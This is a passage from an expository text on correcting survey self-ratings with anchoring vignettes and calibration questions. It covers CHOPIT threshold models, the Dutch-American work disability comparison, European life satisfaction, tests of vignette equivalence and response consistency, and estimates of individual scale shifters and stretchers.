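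The model can also use ties and reversals. It estimates Jane's level at 0.845 and Moses's at 0.621, a small gap compared with the noise. By these estimates, about 42% of respondents would see Moses as having more say than Jane, though many of them would still give both the same rating. CHOPIT allows for reversals between vignettes this close and uses their frequency to estimate the gap. But if some respondents understood Jane's situation differently, the model would treat that as noise too.

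### What the model assumes in return

CHOPIT gives the same thresholds to everyone with the same measured characteristics. If Ana and Ben match on age, sex, country and education, the model won't detect that Ben uses a narrower range of the scale, even if both have rated vignettes. Recoding could detect it, because it compares each person's self-rating with their own vignette ratings. CHOPIT therefore works better for comparing groups than for correcting one person's answer.

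The estimates of β are sound only if V includes enough characteristics that self-ratings and vignette ratings are unrelated among respondents who share those characteristics. Researchers can check whether, among such respondents, those who rate themselves higher also tend to rate the vignettes higher. If they do, V is missing something that affects their thresholds.

The model also assumes that errors are normally distributed and that the perceived level has the same spread for everyone, whatever their characteristics. If levels are more spread out in one group, part of that difference may appear in the model as a difference in thresholds. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026) relaxes the equal-spread assumption by letting both the average and the spread differ between groups.

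King and colleagues tested CHOPIT on 1,000 simulated datasets in which people in one country had levels and thresholds that were both 1 unit higher. Ordinary ordered probit found no difference in levels between the countries, while CHOPIT recovered the difference almost exactly. They generated the data from their own model, so the test shows that the method works when its assumptions are true, but not how large the errors would be otherwise.

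### Threshold differences that characteristics don't explain

Kapteyn and colleagues added a personal term, uᵢ, to the first threshold:

τᵢ₁ = Xᵢγ₁ + uᵢ

Because each later threshold adds to the one before it, uᵢ shifts all of a respondent's thresholds by the same amount. Two people with the same characteristics can now have different thresholds.

We can't infer uᵢ from a single self-rating, because someone whose thresholds are all 0.3 higher than expected gives the same answer as someone who perceives their own level as 0.3 lower. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) explains that in a model where the error is added to the level, the distinction between personal thresholds and the error is a matter of normalisation. Several vignette ratings by the same person do provide evidence about uᵢ. If Ben rates every vignette lower than people like him usually do, his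 thresholds are probably higher than theirs.

In their study of work disability, Kapteyn and colleagues estimated that uᵢ had a standard deviation of 3.62, on a scale where the unexplained differences in disability had a standard deviation of 10. People's thresholds therefore differed in ways that age, sex, education and health did not explain. Leaving uᵢ out hardly changed the comparison between countries, because threshold differences unrelated to country largely average out. These differences would matter much more when comparing two individuals, such as Ana and Ben.

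This extension captures only personal shifts. The gaps between thresholds still depend entirely on measured characteristics, so a personal stretch like Ben's remains uncorrected. King and colleagues left a term for personal shifts out of their model, partly because it would rule out collecting self-ratings and vignette ratings from separate samples. Kapteyn and colleagues could include one because some of their respondents had given both kinds of rating.

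### Work disability in the United States and the Netherlands

Kapteyn and colleagues wanted to know why so many more Dutch people than Americans report a health problem that limits the work they can do. Among people aged 45 to 54, the rates were 36.8% in the Netherlands and 17.6% in the United States. The Dutch did not appear to be in worse health. For example, 16.5% of Dutch people aged 55 to 64 reported arthritis, compared with 28.8% of Americans.

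The researchers gave fifteen vignettes, five each about pain, emotional problems and heart disease, to 1,978 people in a Dutch internet panel and 672 people in an American one. In the mildest pain vignette, Katie occasionally has back pain at work, but not in the last several months. Among Americans, 38% said she was not limited at all, compared with 25% of the Dutch. In the most severe pain vignette, Mark has pain in his back and legs almost all the time, and 82% of Americans called him severely or extremely limited, compared with 61% of the Dutch.

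The Dutch therefore used the middle of the scale more. On a yes-or-no question, their readiness to see a mild limitation matters most, because it lowers the point at which they answer "yes". The Americans had answered only the yes-or-no question about themselves, while the Dutch had also answered a five-category version. Kapteyn and colleagues used the Dutch answers to estimate where "yes" begins on the five-category scale, then assumed that the same relationship held in the United States.

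To get a larger American sample, they added 15,740 people from the Health and Retirement Study, who had rated themselves but had not rated any vignettes. They then predicted what Dutch people aged 51 to 64 would report if they used American thresholds.

| Vignettes used for the correction | Netherlands | United States | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with the same thresholds for everyone | 35.8% | 22.7% | 13.1 |
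| All fifteen | 28.3% | 22.8% | 5.5 |
| Emotional problems only | 24.3% | 22.8% | 1.5 |
| Pain only | 28.2% | 22.8% | 5.4 |
| Heart disease only | 32.9% | 22.8% | 10.1 |

With all fifteen vignettes, differences in thresholds explain more than half of the gap. They would explain nearly all of it with only the emotional vignettes, and less than a quarter with only the heart vignettes. The survey question covers any health problem, so we can't use it to determine which set is right. A more general model, with separate thresholds for each type of problem, produced rates of 28.5% and 23.1%, close to the main result. There is good evidence that the Dutch have a lower threshold, especially for pain and emotional problems, but how much of the gap this explains is much less certain.

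The remaining gap seems to come from pain. More people reported pain in the Netherlands than in the United States, and it raised their chance of a work disability more. Pain accounted for 13.9 percentage points of the Dutch rate and 7.9 of the American one. That 6-point difference is larger than the remaining gap because several other conditions narrow it.

Disagreement between vignettes can also signal a broader problem with the model, because if the model is right, different vignettes should give the same thresholds, apart from random error. Peracchi and Rossetti (2013), in *The heterogeneous thresholds ordered response model*, developed a formal test of restrictions like this one and applied it to European ratings of pain. The test was less likely to reject the model when they used only one of the three vignettes. This is only weak support for the model, since a single vignette can't be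 compared with others.

### Life satisfaction in ten European countries

In *Do Danes and Italians Rate Life Satisfaction in the Same Way?* (working paper 2011, journal version 2014), Angelini, Cavapozzi and colleagues studied 5,606 people aged 50 and over. More than 90% of the Danes said they were satisfied or very satisfied with their lives, compared with slightly over 60% of the Italians.

Everyone also rated two vignettes. John is a 63-year-old widower who had to stop working because of heart problems, has little money to spare and sees his children and grandchildren regularly. Carry is a 72-year-old widow with a comfortable income, a large circle of friends and painful arthritis. Nearly 80% of Danes thought Carry was satisfied or very satisfied, but fewer than 40% of the French did. In most of the other countries the share was between 50% and 60%.

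The researchers compared ordinary ordered probit with a threshold model like King and colleagues'. Germany is the reference country, so its value is zero in both columns.

| Country | Same thresholds for everyone | Thresholds corrected with vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Sweden | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Netherlands | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| France | −0.19 | 0.29 |
| Czech Republic | −0.25 | −0.45 |
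| Italy | −0.46 | −0.08 |

The correction shrank the difference between Denmark and Italy from 1.08 to 0.13, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. The Netherlands moved to the top and the Czech Republic to the bottom. The typical Dane's threshold for "satisfied" was −1.00 and the typical Italian's was −0.27, so a typical Dane would choose that answer at a lower level of satisfaction than a typical Italian would.

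Angelini and colleagues controlled for health, wealth, education, employment, family contact and social activities, so these figures compare otherwise similar people in different countries and do not rank the countries by average satisfaction. If Danes are more satisfied because they are healthier, for instance, the figure for Denmark excludes that effect.

As a check, they compared their results with the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and national income. Its rank correlation with the country figures rose from 0.58 to 0.90 after the correction. This rise is less impressive than it sounds because eight of the ten countries had index values between 0.940 and 0.958, so much of the ranking depends on tiny differences. It is also unclear why the index should match satisfaction when the model has already made people comparable in health, education and wealth.

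Angelini and colleagues also simulated how respondents would answer if they used another country's thresholds. With Danish thresholds, more than 95% of people in every country would say they were satisfied or very satisfied. With Italian thresholds, the share in Poland would fall from about 96% to 60%. The researchers assigned each person the average satisfaction predicted from their characteristics and left out individual variation, which probably makes the percentages more extreme than those in a real survey. They illustrate the effect of thresholds well but are not forecasts.

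The correction depends heavily on how people in different countries see John and Carry. About 92% of respondents rated the two in the expected order or an order consistent with it, but as with the clean-water vignettes, people can agree on the order and still disagree about how satisfying each life is. If the French think Carry's life is worse than the Danes think it is, the model will wrongly treat their low ratings of her as evidence of high thresholds and raise its estimate of French satisfaction.

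### Thresholds within one country

Differences in thresholds can also distort comparisons between people in the same country. Kapteyn and colleagues found that the most educated Americans had a lower threshold for reporting a work disability than the least educated. The raw answers therefore understated the educational gap in disability, and correcting for thresholds increased the estimated gap from 5.3 to 6.6 on the model's scale. Americans with emotional problems also had lower thresholds, so the correction reduced the estimated effect of those problems on disability from 6.2 to 4.7.

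American women had higher thresholds than American men, but the researchers could establish this only because they had randomised the names in the vignettes. Respondents of both sexes rated a man as more limited than a woman with the same description. If respondents had rated only people of their own sex, the effect of the name would have looked like a difference in thresholds between women and men. King and colleagues' practice of matching the name to the respondent's sex carries this risk.

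Kapteyn and colleagues found much less variation in thresholds among the Dutch, whom they described as more homogeneous. *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage* (2016) studied the citizens of Qatar, another unusually homogeneous population, using vignettes on economic well-being and political efficacy in three nationally representative surveys between 2013 and 2015. Age, sex, education and social class all accounted for important differences in how Qatari citizens used the scales. Ignoring those differences led to misleading conclusions, so a shared nationality and culture are not enough to make people's ratings comparable.

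## Whether the two vignette assumptions hold

Angelini and colleagues found Danes and Italians almost equally satisfied with their lives after correcting for differences in thresholds. This finding is right only if Danes and Italians interpret the descriptions of John and Carry the same way, and judge those lives by the standard they apply to their own. For several years, researchers mostly took these assumptions on trust or checked only that most respondents put the vignettes in the expected order. Economists then developed stricter tests, and many vignettes have failed them.

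### How readers can picture different people

A vignette is only a few sentences long, so readers have to fill in the rest of the person's life. Vignette equivalence fails if groups fill in these details differently. Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues (2015), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research*, give the example of a character who sees a doctor once a year. People in a rich country may see this as a sensible check-up, while people in a poor country may see it as a sign of illness. Grol-Prokopczyk (2014), in *Age and Sex Effects in Anchoring Vignette Studies*, gives the example of an obese character. People who worry about hunger may consider the character healthy, while people who worry about diabetes may not.

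Researchers can observe how respondents order the vignettes, but not the person each respondent pictures when reading one. Respondents who agree on the order may still disagree about the level each vignette describes.

In *Slipping Anchor?* (working paper 2009, journal version 2011), Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues devised a stricter test that uses the distance between two vignettes. Suppose three groups rate a milder and a more severe health vignette, and we record the share of each group that says the character has "mild" difficulty or none. If the noise is normally distributed, a share of 84% means that the group sees the character one standard deviation above its threshold, 98% means two standard deviations above, and 50% means exactly at the threshold.

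| | Milder vignette | More severe vignette | Positions above the threshold | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 84% | 50% | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| Group B | 98% | 84% | 2 and 1 | 1 |
| Group C | 98% | 50% | 2 and 0 | 2 |

Group B gives more generous ratings than group A, but both see the same distance between the characters. A threshold one standard deviation lower would explain this. Any change in threshold would move both characters by the same amount, so it can't explain group C's ratings. At least one character must look different to group C.

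In the statistical model, the perceived level of the first vignette is α₁ plus noise. For every other vignette j, it is αⱼ + Xᵢλⱼ plus noise, where Xᵢ contains the respondent's characteristics, such as age and education. Vignette equivalence requires every λⱼ to be zero. Bago d'Uva and colleagues therefore check whether the model fits significantly better when the λs can differ from zero.

Vignettes can pass this test without being equivalent. Group B might have the same threshold as group A but see both characters as one standard deviation healthier. Its ratings would then be the same as if it saw the characters as group A does but had a threshold shifted by one standard deviation. The test also assumes that people apply the same thresholds to every vignette. If they don't, the vignettes may fail the test even though everyone pictures the same characters, but the correction would then be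 unreliable anyway.

### Mary, Sue and Eve

Bago d'Uva and colleagues applied the test to people aged 50 and over in the English Longitudinal Study of Ageing, using answers from 2006 and 2007. They had ratings of cognition (memory and concentration) from 1,782 people and of mobility from 1,280.

In the cognition vignettes, Mary mislays her keys or glasses once a week but finds them within five minutes. Sue often makes mistakes with new recipes and has to reread them several times. Eve can't concentrate for more than 15 minutes and never finishes a task. Overall, 24% of respondents thought Mary had at least moderate difficulty, compared with 74% for Sue and 92% for Eve, so the order was as intended.

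The distances, however, varied with education, wealth, age and ethnicity. People with qualifications saw a larger gap between Mary and Eve than people with none, by 0.38 or 0.65 standard deviations depending on the level of qualification. The average gap was about 2 standard deviations. For mobility, only education made a clear difference on its own, but Bago d'Uva and colleagues rejected vignette equivalence in both domains.

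They suspected the wording of the vignettes. Phrases such as "often makes mistakes" and "some light household work" leave nearly as much room for interpretation as the answer "mild" does. A vignette written in such terms can reintroduce the differences in interpretation it was meant to correct.

### The World Health Organization's health vignettes

Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues tested some of the most widely used vignettes, which the World Health Organization (WHO) has given to nearly 350,000 people in 70 countries. Their data came from 52,388 respondents in ten of these countries and covered eight areas of health, with five vignettes each. About a quarter of the respondents rated the vignettes for any one area.

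Respondents often got even the order of the vignettes wrong. Counting ties as correct, the share who put all five WHO vignettes in the expected order ranged from 44% for sleep to 70% for mobility. In a separate American survey with three vignettes per area, the share ranged from 71% to 91%. The comparison is somewhat biased against the WHO vignettes, because a respondent can reverse any of ten pairs when there are five vignettes, but only three pairs when there are three.

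The vignettes failed the distance test in all eight areas. With samples this large, even trivial differences can be statistically significant, so Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues also looked at how large the differences were. Those between countries were much larger than those between men and women, age groups or levels of education. The table gives their estimates for pain, for a man under 50 who completed primary school. Each figure is the distance from the most severe vignette, in standard deviations of the noise.

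| Pain vignette | Ghana | Mexico | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 3.50 | 1.29 | 3.80 |
| Second | 2.38 | 0.74 | 2.40 |
| Third | 1.53 | 0.63 | 2.30 |
| Fourth | 0.74 | 0.19 | 1.78 |

Mexicans may have pictured the characters the same way as other respondents but answered with more noise. The model assumes the same amount of noise in every country, so noisier answers make all the vignettes look closer together. This roughly fits the Mexican distances, all four of which are between a quarter and two-fifths of the Ghanaian ones. Another possibility, suggested by Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues, is that some Mexicans took "cannot do" in the lowest category, "Extreme/Cannot do", to mean that they couldn't answer the question. Only 14% of Mexicans chose that category for the most severe pain vignette, compared with 49% elsewhere.

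Chinese and Ghanaian respondents saw nearly the same distance between the mildest and most severe vignettes, but Chinese respondents put the fourth vignette more than twice as far from the most severe one as Ghanaian respondents did. A difference in noise can't explain this, so it is much better evidence that people in the two countries understood at least one description differently.

Some pairs of countries did pass, such as Ghana and South Africa for mobility, and France and the Netherlands for sleep. The differences between countries did not follow economic development. Differences within the United States were smaller but still noticeable. Among white men under 60, those with no degree placed the mildest and most severe pain vignettes 2.56 standard deviations apart, compared with 3.65 for those with a graduate degree.

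*Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* (2013) reports a similar pattern for mobility and cognition in eight African and Asian countries. It found violations of both assumptions between countries, but vignette equivalence held within some countries, mostly in Africa.

Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues describe a 2010 study in which Corrado and Weeks applied the distance test to life satisfaction vignettes from the same European survey that Angelini and colleagues used. Corrado and Weeks rejected vignette equivalence across eleven countries, although it seemed to hold within some small groups of countries. This makes the corrected ranking of European countries less secure.

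### Deaton's objection

Even if everyone pictures the same character, people may judge that character by a different standard than they apply to themselves. Someone who has stopped working may feel pressure to describe their own health as poor, and may gain financially from doing so. They have no such reason to exaggerate a stranger's problems, so their vignette ratings would not reveal this bias.

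Angus Deaton raised a more general objection in *Comment on "Work Disability, Work, and Justification Bias in Europe and the United States"* (2011). Kapteyn and colleagues had found that Americans and Europeans rated their own work disability about the same, but that Americans rated the people in the vignettes as less disabled. They concluded that Americans have tougher standards, so an American is more disabled than a European who gives the same self-rating. Deaton pointed out that Americans might instead be tougher only on other people. Their self-ratings would then be accurate, and disability would be equally common in both places.

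Suppose Americans and Europeans both rate their own disability 3 out of 5 on average, but Americans rate a vignette 2.5 and Europeans rate it 3. These ratings fit equally well with Kapteyn and colleagues' interpretation, which would raise the American average to 3.5, and with Deaton's, which would leave it at 3.

Deaton argued that the vignette method replaces the assumption that self-ratings are comparable between countries with the assumption that empathy is comparable between them. He thought the two assumptions were about equally plausible. One could write vignettes to measure empathy, but these would need vignettes of their own, and so on.

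The objection concerns differences in empathy between groups. If Americans and Europeans both rated strangers half a point more harshly than themselves, the comparison between them would still be correct.

Deaton also doubted vignette equivalence, partly because he became much more sympathetic to other people's joint pain after his own hip trouble and surgery. A reader who has had a condition may therefore see more suffering in the same vignette than a reader who hasn't.

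His argument is right when researchers have only the ratings. But sometimes they can also measure people's actual level, and then they can find out whether those people rate themselves by the same standard they use for the vignettes.

### Checking self-ratings against measured abilities

Bago d'Uva and colleagues used nine tests of cognition, which included recalling ten words, naming as many animals as possible in a minute, doing simple arithmetic and answering questions about a medicine label. For mobility, they used a timed 8-foot walk and yes-or-no answers about tasks such as dressing and climbing stairs.

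They assumed that these measures capture every difference in actual health between groups. Under this assumption, two groups with the same test results who rate themselves differently must have different thresholds. They could therefore estimate the self-rating thresholds without vignettes. If response consistency holds, these thresholds should match those estimated from the vignettes.

The strict test checks whether the two sets of thresholds are equal. It can give the wrong result if the measures miss something or if vignette equivalence fails, so the researchers added a weaker test that checks only whether the gaps between thresholds are equal. If the measures miss a difference of 0.3 in actual cognition between two groups, every estimated threshold for one group is off by 0.3. Subtracting one threshold from the next cancels this error, so the gaps stay the same.

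| What should be equal | Cognition | Mobility |
|---|---|---|
| Distances between vignettes (vignette equivalence) | p < 0.001 | p = 0.001 |
| Thresholds for self and vignettes (strict test of response consistency) | p = 0.003 | p < 0.001 |
| Gaps between thresholds (weaker test of response consistency) | p = 0.287 | p = 0.026 |

A small p-value means differences this large would be unlikely if the assumption were true. Bago d'Uva and colleagues therefore rejected equality in every case except the gaps for cognition. They suggest the strict test may have failed for cognition because people saw the vignettes differently, in which case response consistency could still hold.

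The weaker test offers little reassurance, though. Few people had chosen the two worst categories, so the researchers merged them with "moderate". This left three categories and two thresholds, so there was only one gap to compare. The weaker test also can't detect people who judge themselves more harshly than others by a constant amount, since that moves all their thresholds equally. Deaton's objection and the worry about people who have stopped working are both about this kind of difference.

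With test results held constant, people under 65 who weren't working had thresholds for rating their own cognition that were 0.40 and 0.32 higher than those of working people, so they reported difficulty more readily. Their thresholds for the vignettes differed by only −0.06 and 0.10, and neither difference was statistically significant. This pattern would appear if they exaggerated their own problems to justify not working, or if they had real difficulties that the nine tests missed. For mobility, the researchers found no clear sign of such exaggeration, although trouble moving around is a common reason for giving up work.

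The most dramatic failure was for ethnicity. With measured mobility held constant, white respondents rated their own mobility more favourably than other respondents did, but rated the vignettes less favourably. A vignette correction would therefore have adjusted the self-ratings in the wrong direction. However, 98.8% of the mobility sample was white, so this result depends on about 15 non-white respondents.

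The method worked better for education. Among people with similar test results, those with qualifications seemed somewhat less likely to report moderate or worse difficulty with their own cognition, though this estimate was imprecise. They were also less likely to report such difficulty for the people in the vignettes. The correction would therefore have moved the comparison in the right direction, even though vignette equivalence failed.

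### More favourable evidence on response consistency

Self-ratings of drinking are easier to check than self-ratings of cognition because people can count drinks. Van Soest and colleagues (2011) asked Irish students to rate their own drinking and that of vignette characters on a scale from "mild" to "extreme". Each vignette stated how many drinks the character had in a night, which is less open to interpretation than "often makes mistakes". The researchers could compare the students' self-ratings with the amounts they reported drinking.

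Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues count this among the more compelling tests of response consistency, and say that most studies before *Slipping Anchor?* had supported the assumption. But students can understate both how much they drink and how serious their drinking is, so the reported amount is a weaker check than an eye chart. Few other topics have such a natural unit of measurement, and a method that works for drinking may not work for pain.

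Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues also found encouraging results for eyesight and mobility in six of the WHO countries. They estimated one set of thresholds from the vignettes and another from self-ratings combined with measures such as eye tests and timed walks. The two sets had very similar spacing overall, although they matched almost perfectly for eyesight in India and poorly in Russia. The researchers had to line up the two sets before comparing them, so they could not have detected a constant difference between how people judge themselves and how they judge others. The comparison therefore leaves Deaton's objection open, as the weaker English test does.

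In *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency* (2011), Kapteyn, Smith and van Soest tested response consistency for sleep, mobility, concentration, breathing and mood. It seemed to hold for sleep. For the other four, either response consistency or one of the test's additional assumptions was false, and the researchers thought the additional assumptions were more likely to be at fault. Deaton suggested testing response consistency more directly by asking people to rate somebody with exactly the same condition as their own. If they rated that person differently from themselves, they would clearly be using two standards.

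### The age and sex of the character

Surveys often ask respondents to imagine that the vignette characters are their own age, but people seem to forget this. In an earlier study of adults in Wisconsin, Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues found that older people rated the health vignettes more harshly than younger people did. After correction, health did not appear to decline with age, which is implausible. The older respondents had probably pictured someone younger and applied a higher standard than they used for themselves.

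Grol-Prokopczyk tried two remedies with 1,765 Americans. One was a short, prominent instruction that the characters were "people your age", and the other was an age close to the respondent's own printed beside each name, as in "John, age 65". Both seemed to improve response consistency compared with earlier surveys. She had no objective measures of health, so she judged success by whether older people stopped rating the vignettes more harshly. This evidence is indirect, but the instruction is easy to add.

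She also randomly assigned respondents to rate characters of their own or the opposite sex. With some avoidable exceptions, differences in ratings came from the respondent's sex rather than the character's. Kapteyn and colleagues had found the opposite for work disability, so the character's sex may matter for some topics and not others.

Matching a vignette's character to the respondent makes response consistency more plausible but can undermine vignette equivalence. If a 50-year-old and an 80-year-old each read about someone their own age who tires after walking a kilometre, the correction assumes that the two characters have the same actual level of mobility. That assumption is reasonable if the survey measures how far people can walk, but not if respondents take "mobility" to mean mobility for one's age.

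### Students' ratings of their teachers

The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which tests 15-year-olds around the world, used vignettes on a large scale in 2012. In earlier ratings, students who reported more motivation and confidence in mathematics did somewhat better at it than others in their country, but countries with higher average ratings did worse. In a field trial for the 2012 survey, correcting the ratings with vignettes made the relation between countries positive and strengthened the one within countries. The trial used convenience samples of 200 to 1,000 students in each country.

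In *Effects of anchoring vignettes on comparability and predictive validity of student self-reports*, He, Buchholz and Klieme (2017) analyzed main survey data from 296,415 students in 64 countries and regions. They used three vignettes to recode students' ratings of how much support their mathematics teacher gave, and another three for ratings of how well the teacher managed the class. The corrected ratings tended to be more comparable between countries and had a more positive relation to mathematics scores. The corrected ratings were also less strongly related to students' other ratings, as one would expect if the correction had removed shared response styles. Asian countries and regions rose to the top for teacher support.

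These results are promising, but a stronger relation to achievement doesn't prove that the correction worked. In a study by He and colleagues, students who put the vignettes in the wrong order tended to be poorer and to do worse in mathematics. The vignette ratings therefore contain information about mathematical ability. The recoding mixes some of it into the corrected ratings, so those ratings could predict achievement better even if they measured teacher support no better than before.

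Students may also interpret the teacher support vignettes differently. The most supportive teacher sets homework every other day and returns the answers before examinations. The middle one also returns the answers but sets homework only once a week. Students say whether they agree that each teacher "is concerned about students' learning". In a school where teachers set little homework by choice, students might think the first teacher is no more concerned than the second. PISA has no independent measure of how supportive each teacher is, so nobody can check the new country ranking directly.

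### Writing better vignettes

Bago d'Uva and colleagues recommend describing specific activities and saying exactly how often problems occur. This is easier for walking than for pain or depression, where much of what matters is how the person feels.

Concrete details can still mean different things in different places. Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues point to WHO vignettes that mention pain from computer work or difficulty reading a newspaper, which readers may understand differently where few people use computers or can read. They doubt that poor translation explains most of the failures, because the WHO checks its translations carefully. They recommend working with experts on local culture, who may need to change an example instead of translating it. Researchers must then judge whether the new example describes the same level as the old one. If they are wrong, they will create the difference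 they wanted to remove.

Another option is to leave out culturally loaded details. *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults*, a Swedish study, used vignettes about tiredness, pain and enjoyment of life that named no disease, and gave the characters common Swedish names. Naming no disease avoids the problem of respondents knowing different amounts about a particular illness, but a general description leaves them more details to fill in.

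Pictures reduce the amount of text to interpret and translate. They did not remove the differences between groups in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, but Verneuer-Emre, Eifler and Dülmer (2022) report in *Vignette Analysis* that pictures improved response consistency. Pictures seem worth using for problems they can show, such as those with mobility, but poor sleep and a lack of political influence are harder to draw.

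### When a flawed correction is better than none

Bago d'Uva and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are demanding, and that researchers may be content to know the direction of a bias without its exact size. A correction can therefore be useful even if the vignettes fail these tests. Whether it improves a comparison depends on how differently the groups understand the vignettes and how differently they use the scale.

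Suppose response consistency holds and two groups are equally healthy, but one rates any given level of health 0.8 points higher. If that group also sees the vignette character as 0.3 points healthier, its vignette ratings will be 1.1 points higher. Subtracting 1.1 from the apparent health difference of 0.8 gives −0.3, so the error shrinks but changes direction. If the groups differed by only 0.1 in scale use, the correction would be 0.4, and the error would grow from 0.1 to 0.3. The error after correction is always the size of the disagreement about the vignette, so correcting helps if that disagreement is smaller than the difference in scale use.

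Researchers observe only the sum of the two, but the distance test puts a lower limit on the disagreement. Chinese and Ghanaian respondents differed by 1.04 standard deviations in how far apart they placed the two most severe pain vignettes, so they must disagree about at least one of them by 0.52 or more. By comparison, the life satisfaction correction changed the gap between Denmark and Italy by 0.95. The two figures concern different topics, and disagreements about several vignettes may partly cancel out. Still, when respondents in two countries read vignettes as differently as those in China and Ghana do, the correction could easily add as much error as it removes.

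A correction is easier to defend if it is much larger than the disagreement found by the distance test, if different vignettes lead to similar results, and if an outside measure supports a correction in the same direction. The comparison of eyesight in China and Slovakia had such a measure. The Dutch and American comparison of work disability did not, and its result depended heavily on the choice of vignettes. One could reasonably conclude that the raw gap in work disability overstates the true gap, but not estimate the size of the true gap.

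Comparing uncorrected ratings also requires an assumption, which is that the groups use the scale in the same way. If the raw and corrected ratings put two groups in the same order, a researcher can be somewhat more confident in that order. If the correction reverses the order and there is no outside measure to check it against, the researcher should publish both results and say that the order is unknown.

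## Calibration questions for continuous scales

Many vignettes fail because readers fill in the rest of a character's life differently. Researchers can avoid this by instead estimating each person's scale use from the ratings they have already given. This needs no extra questions, but it removes some of the differences that researchers want to measure. They can also replace the character with something that leaves little to fill in, such as a grey circle whose darkness everyone rates from 0 to 100.

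### Standardising each person's answers

The simplest correction that needs no extra questions is to standardise each person's ratings so that everyone has the same average and spread. Suppose Eva, Finn and Gita rate their health, job and marriage from 0 to 10. Eva and Gita report their true levels, while Finn adds 3 points to each rating.

| | True levels | Ratings | Standardised ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
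| Eva | 8, 9, 10 | 8, 9, 10 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Finn | 5, 6, 7 | 8, 9, 10 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Gita | 5, 6, 7 | 5, 6, 7 | −1, 0, 1 |

All three now look the same. This is right for Finn and Gita, who are equally well off. But Eva is 3 points better off than both of them in every part of her life, and the correction has erased that difference. Dividing by the spread can erase real differences too. If people rate only their job and marriage, someone with a wonderful job and a miserable marriage ends up with the same numbers as someone whose job is slightly better than their marriage.

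Standardised ratings still show which part of a person's life is going best, so they are useful for studying patterns within a person, but they can't show who is better off overall.

In *Overcoming Scale Usage Heterogeneity* (2001), Peter Rossi, Zvi Gilula and Greg Allenby developed a more sophisticated correction, using a hierarchical Bayesian model in which people's shifts and stretches vary around a population average. The model pulls uncertain estimates towards that average, which makes it less sensitive to random error than simple standardising. But Benjamin and colleagues' objection to standardising also applies here. Eva and Finn gave identical ratings, so any model that uses only those ratings would produce the same estimates for both.

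Some researchers use separate control questions, such as a random selection from unrelated psychological questionnaires. If Finn rates everything high, he should rate these high too. The method assumes that, among people who use the scale the same way, answers to the control questions are unrelated to what is being studied. This is hard to believe for life satisfaction, which is probably related to most of what psychologists ask about. Eva might score high on the control questions because her life is going well.

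### Circles, curves and maps

Benjamin and colleagues use calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everyone. A calibration question can use a vignette or a picture. Their main survey included 18, in sets of three that showed a low, a medium and a high level on the same screen. Nine were visual questions about how dark a circle was, how curvy some line segments were, or how large a region of a fictional continent was. The other nine were vignettes about memory, access to information, and crime and violence in the respondent's surroundings.

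Respondents answered the calibration questions on a slider that ran from 0, "Lowest level possible", to 100, "Highest level possible", and used the same slider to rate 33 aspects of their own well-being. The calibration questions avoided pictures with a natural unit, such as a partly shaded circle, where respondents could have estimated the percentage.

Benjamin and colleagues recruited people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Between June and December 2022, 5,970 people completed the survey, and the main analysis uses the 3,358 who passed strict quality checks. They were younger and better educated than the American population.

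Someone may use a scale one way to rate happiness and another way to rate the darkness of a circle. Benjamin and colleagues call the part of a person's scale use that is common to all topics general scale use. Only vignettes about life satisfaction can fully reveal how people use the scale for life satisfaction, but people are also most likely to interpret these vignettes in different ways. A circle leaves little room for interpretation, but ratings of its darkness may reveal little about how people rate their lives.

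The researchers chose to correct for general scale use. This requires a broader version of response consistency, in which people use the scale for well-being the same way they use it, on average, for calibration questions at the same level. The well-being researcher Caspar Kaiser doubts that any single question can be both clear enough and close enough to well-being. His review is one of two in *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), published by The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research.

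### Estimating the shifter and the stretcher

The model compares each person with the average respondent. Let w be the rating that respondents would give on average if they were all in this person's situation, and let r be the person's own rating. Leaving out random error and differences between topics,

r − γ = α + β(w − γ)

where α is the person's shifter, β is their stretcher and γ is a central point on the scale. The average shifter is 0 and the average stretcher is 1.

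Suppose Ana is the average respondent, and Ben's rule on a scale from 0 to 100 is r = 20 + 0.5w. His stretcher is 0.5. If γ, the level at which the shift is measured, is 60, his shifter is −10, because he reports 50 at that level. Measured at level 0, his shift would be +20, even though he rates things lower than Ana does over most of the scale. People with small stretchers tend to have high ratings at 0, as Ben does, so Benjamin and colleagues measure the shift at the level where it is unrelated to the stretcher, which was 59.9 in their sample.

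Estimates of a person's stretcher and shifter come from a straight line fitted through their ratings of the calibration questions, plotted against everyone's average rating of each question. For example, if three questions have averages of 30, 60 and 80, and Ben rates them 35, 50 and 60, the line through these points has a slope of 0.5, which is his stretcher. The line's height at 60 gives his shifter.

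The researchers found large differences between people. The shifter had a standard deviation of 7.9 points, and 95% of stretchers were between 0.4 and 1.6. Two people at level 80 with no shift and stretchers of 0.4 and 1.6 would report 68 and 92. Random error was also large, with a standard deviation of about 16 points for the main error term, which includes slips in moving the slider.

Demographic characteristics explained only 7% of the variation in shifters and 14% in stretchers, so most of the variation was between people in the same demographic groups. CHOPIT, the threshold model, would miss these differences.

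A second survey repeated the 18 questions with 2,472 of the respondents, typically seven weeks later. About 89% of the variation in stretchers (how widely people spread their ratings) persisted, compared with 55% of the variation in shifters (how high they rate things). Studies that follow people over time and subtract each person's average therefore remove only part of the differences in shift. Kaiser points out in his review that the rest can bias the results if it is related to what the researchers are studying.

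### Why correcting one person's rating goes wrong

In principle, researchers could use the two estimates to correct each person's rating. Rearranging the model gives

w = (r − γ − α) / β + γ

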